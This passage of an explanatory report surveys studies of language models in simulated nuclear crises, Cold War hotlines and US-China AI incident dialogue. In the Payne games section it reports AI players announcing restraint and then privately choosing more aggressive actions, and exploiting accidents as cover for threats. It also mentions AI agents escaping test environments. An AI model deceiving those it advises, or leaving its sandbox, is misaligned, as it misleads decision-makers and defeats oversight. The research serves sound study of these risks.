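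All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. In the neutral scenario, nuclear attacks made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's, and about 7% of those taken by a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but later work started from the same setup.

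Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with a small model that had little safety training. When they added fewer than 50 words telling the model to consider de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it launched no nuclear attacks. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

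The finding that fewer than 50 words of instructions can make a model much more cautious is reassuring for an army that wants a cautious adviser, but not for its rival, since an operator can also delete those words. A foreign inspector could confirm which model an army uses and still misjudge its advice, because the operator can change the instructions between questions.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

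In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both actions took effect at the same time.

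At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games included threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. The players never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. When they backed down, they only reduced their level of violence. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time.

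GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. Against the other models, it lost every open-ended game but won 75% of those with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all its games with deadlines. A government that had tested the model only in open-ended games would have thought it much more restrained than it was under a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

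The games also included accidents. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that player. The opponent saw the action but could not tell that it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Players sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents, for instance reasoning that one would make them look dangerously unpredictable or provide cover for a deliberate threat.

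Two of the three full-scale nuclear wars came from such accidents. This resembles the thesis in that one side acted unintentionally and the other could not tell. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen a wide nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other, so the accidents made extreme choices worse and did not start a war from a calm standoff.

The players' announcements were also less reliable at higher levels of escalation, where they mattered more. At low levels, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced, and at the highest levels 60% were. An opponent that had learned to trust Claude's early statements would have been badly misled later.

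### Why the results differ

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models for single recommendations in 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country the model was advising, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

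Game length explains part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the pressure that builds when an opponent keeps escalating.

Jensen and colleagues' more useful finding for military planners may be that the models' answers were unstable. They asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again.

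Models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. On questions about joining arms control agreements, two models declined to cooperate about 70% of the time. In a small test where models could reject the listed options, they did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

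A game's design can also produce escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and let the AI players set their own goals and write their own moves. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say whether the explicit goal, the format or the model mattered most.

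Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate in simulated crises because of their training data. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve in much more depth than how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing it. The training data contain these statements but few of the private discussions in which officials express doubts. The instructions given to a model could also contribute, since an explicit order to win may bring out patterns that the training data made likely.

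### Comparing models with people

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same simulated crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the second stage, an American AI weapon misfires and kills some of the Chinese crew, and each team has to plan a response.

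GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the teams of human experts did, while the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the teams on only 10 and 9. All three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. The simulated discussions stayed harmonious, although people with such different views would presumably have argued.

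The human teams' choices depended on whether China was escalating the crisis, but not on how accurate the AI weapon was or how well its crew had trained. This is slight evidence that leaders in a crisis would respond more to a rival's behavior than to technical assurances about its AI. However, the experiment varied the quality of the teams' own weapon, and no team had to judge China's AI.

In a smaller exercise, *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI), compared human and AI versions of the US National Security Council in a simulated Taiwan crisis. The humans kept escalating, while the AI played defensively. The team playing China attacked two islands held by Taiwan when it faced the AI, but backed down against the humans. NSI recommends more games before drawing conclusions about such models' reliability. The players on the Chinese team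 were Americans, who may have misjudged how China would reason, but their choice illustrates how restraint can invite aggression as well as reduce tension.

None of these studies can show that the United States or China would escalate. Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about the people who would decide on nuclear war. A real president has advisers, remembers earlier crises and fears dying, unlike a model choosing from a list. The games are more relevant to the advice an officer might receive if the army uses a similar model with similar instructions. Outsiders could judge this only if they knew which model and instructions the army uses, and developers have released newer models since most of these tests.

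### Minutes to judge an AI incident

American and Chinese experts had held 11 rounds of unofficial dialogue by January 2025, according to Brookings (2025). In September 2026, two participants published the proposals on human control described earlier. AsiaOne reports that they warned a crisis might begin if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaving Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

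Tianjiao Jiang describes a version in which no government orders an attack. One country's defensive AI detects suspicious activity and responds automatically. The other country's system treats the response as an attack and retaliates before either government understands what happened. AI agents have already left test environments and entered other computer systems, so a government could plausibly claim that a deliberate attack was an accident.

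James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies writing for the Modern War Institute, explains why an accident in a nuclear command network would be especially dangerous. Some command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a cyberattack on conventional forces might disable part of the nuclear system by mistake. The victim might then feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost the ability to do so. Johnson wrote this before the current generation of AI agents, and he did not estimate how likely such a mistake is. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao quotes Melanie Sisson, the dialogue's other author, as writing that no widely accepted method exists for estimating the probability of an AI-powered military crisis.

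In the 1979 missile alarm, the question was whether there were missiles in the air, which satellites could detect. After a cyber incident, the victim may know that an intrusion has happened but not whether anyone ordered it. Satellites cannot observe an order. The rival may send a message about the incident, but the more likely it is that the rival would have sent the same message after a deliberate attack, the less the victim can learn from it.

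An example with invented numbers shows how little a bare message might help. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. An innocent government would report an accident 95% of the time, and a guilty one would claim the same 80% of the time. The message lowers the chance that the attack was deliberate only to about 46%. But suppose the rival also shuts down the system while the victim watches, and hands over its records. If an innocent government would do this 80% of the time and a guilty one only 10%, the chance falls to about 11%. Engineers and diplomats would have to agree on such evidence before a crisis, because they could not design it in a few minutes.

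### Cold War hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages traveled. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. He told Moscow that American aircraft were flying toward the ship to help and were not joining the war. Soviet vessels were following the American fleet, so Moscow did not have to rely on his word alone.

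In December 1979, Carter used the line to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter publicly called this false, since Soviet forces had just overthrown and killed the Afghan leader. The line worked on both occasions, but the recipients relied on other evidence to judge whether the messages were true.

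The 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other at once about any accident or unexplained incident that could lead to nuclear war, and in 1976 they agreed on a format for urgent messages about such events. The Soviet leadership still complained to Washington after hearing reports of the November 1979 false alarm, as the National Security Archive recounts. A false alarm in one country can frighten the other, which has no way to check that the first country's officers will recognize the next one in time.

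### Rules that both sides can see

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and some had collided. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and to signal their intentions. Officers met every year to go through complaints.

Accounts of the agreement usually credit it with reducing dangerous encounters, though relations had also improved for other reasons in 1972. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. Like the battleship treaties, the agreement had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because the crew of the other ship could see and photograph any violation.

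Lamberth and Scharre see some promise in similar rules for autonomous ships. The existing agreement has a gap for uncrewed craft, according to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*. A Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it, which would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Compliance with a rule extended to drones could be checked without knowing whether a person or a program was flying them. But a ship's crew could not check whether another ship was following a rule that a person must approve each attack, because they could not see whether anyone had approved it.

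### What messages alone can do

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a rare experiment on communication that players could not verify. Two copies of a language model repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as one attacked. Each would gain most by attacking a peaceful opponent, but both would do better by keeping the peace than by fighting. Chupilkin ran 80 games under each set of rules, using four models. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and in 42.5% of the games where players could exchange non-binding messages.

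The kinds of war that remained are more revealing than the total:

| Outcome in 80 games | No messages | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacked at once | 27 | 7 |
| Only one attacked | 25 | 27 |
| No war | 28 | 46 |

Messages prevented most of the wars in which both sides attacked. Many of these wars may have started because each side feared the other would strike first. Messages did not reduce one-sided attacks. If states behaved the same way, unverified promises would calm two frightened governments but would not protect either from a rival that intended to attack. Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states, and the players were language models, which could have learned this logic from game theory textbooks. When he told them that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, as those textbooks predict.

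### Calls to Beijing

A message helps only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. According to AsiaOne, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University said that Chinese officials avoid talking to the United States until their leaders have decided on a response, which may take "days if not longer". The expert dialogue's scenarios allow only minutes. An unanswered call would also be ambiguous, because Washington could not tell whether Beijing was guilty or just slow to decide.

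Some of this silence may be deliberate. War on the Rocks describes Beijing as treating military communication lines as a reward for less hostile American behavior, while Washington sees them as most useful when relations are worst. China may also want to keep American forces away from its coast by making their commanders feel that operating there is risky, and a reliable hotline would reduce that sense of risk.

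*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, finds that Washington and Beijing can sustain military talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both see a practical benefit. Their example is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They recommend a standing dialogue on AI with the same features. This could build habits and contacts before a crisis, though regular meetings do not guarantee that an officer will be allowed to answer a hotline call at night.

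Lonergan sees both obstacles and opportunities for such measures on AI. The American and Chinese governments regard AI as central to their rivalry, but both fear what it could do to decisions about nuclear weapons. Beijing also worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's security. American negotiators cannot easily address that concern, but it may give China another reason to talk. The dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 would not change the balance of AI power, which probably made them easier to accept.

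Confidence-building measures are fragile because they are informal. Lawfare notes that they can steady a tense situation and require little trust to begin, but that a government can also withdraw from them to protest a rival's actions. China suspended several military dialogues with the United States after Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. A crisis over Taiwan could close the AI channel just when officers needed it, because an automated cyber exchange or a drone accident would be hardest to interpret then.
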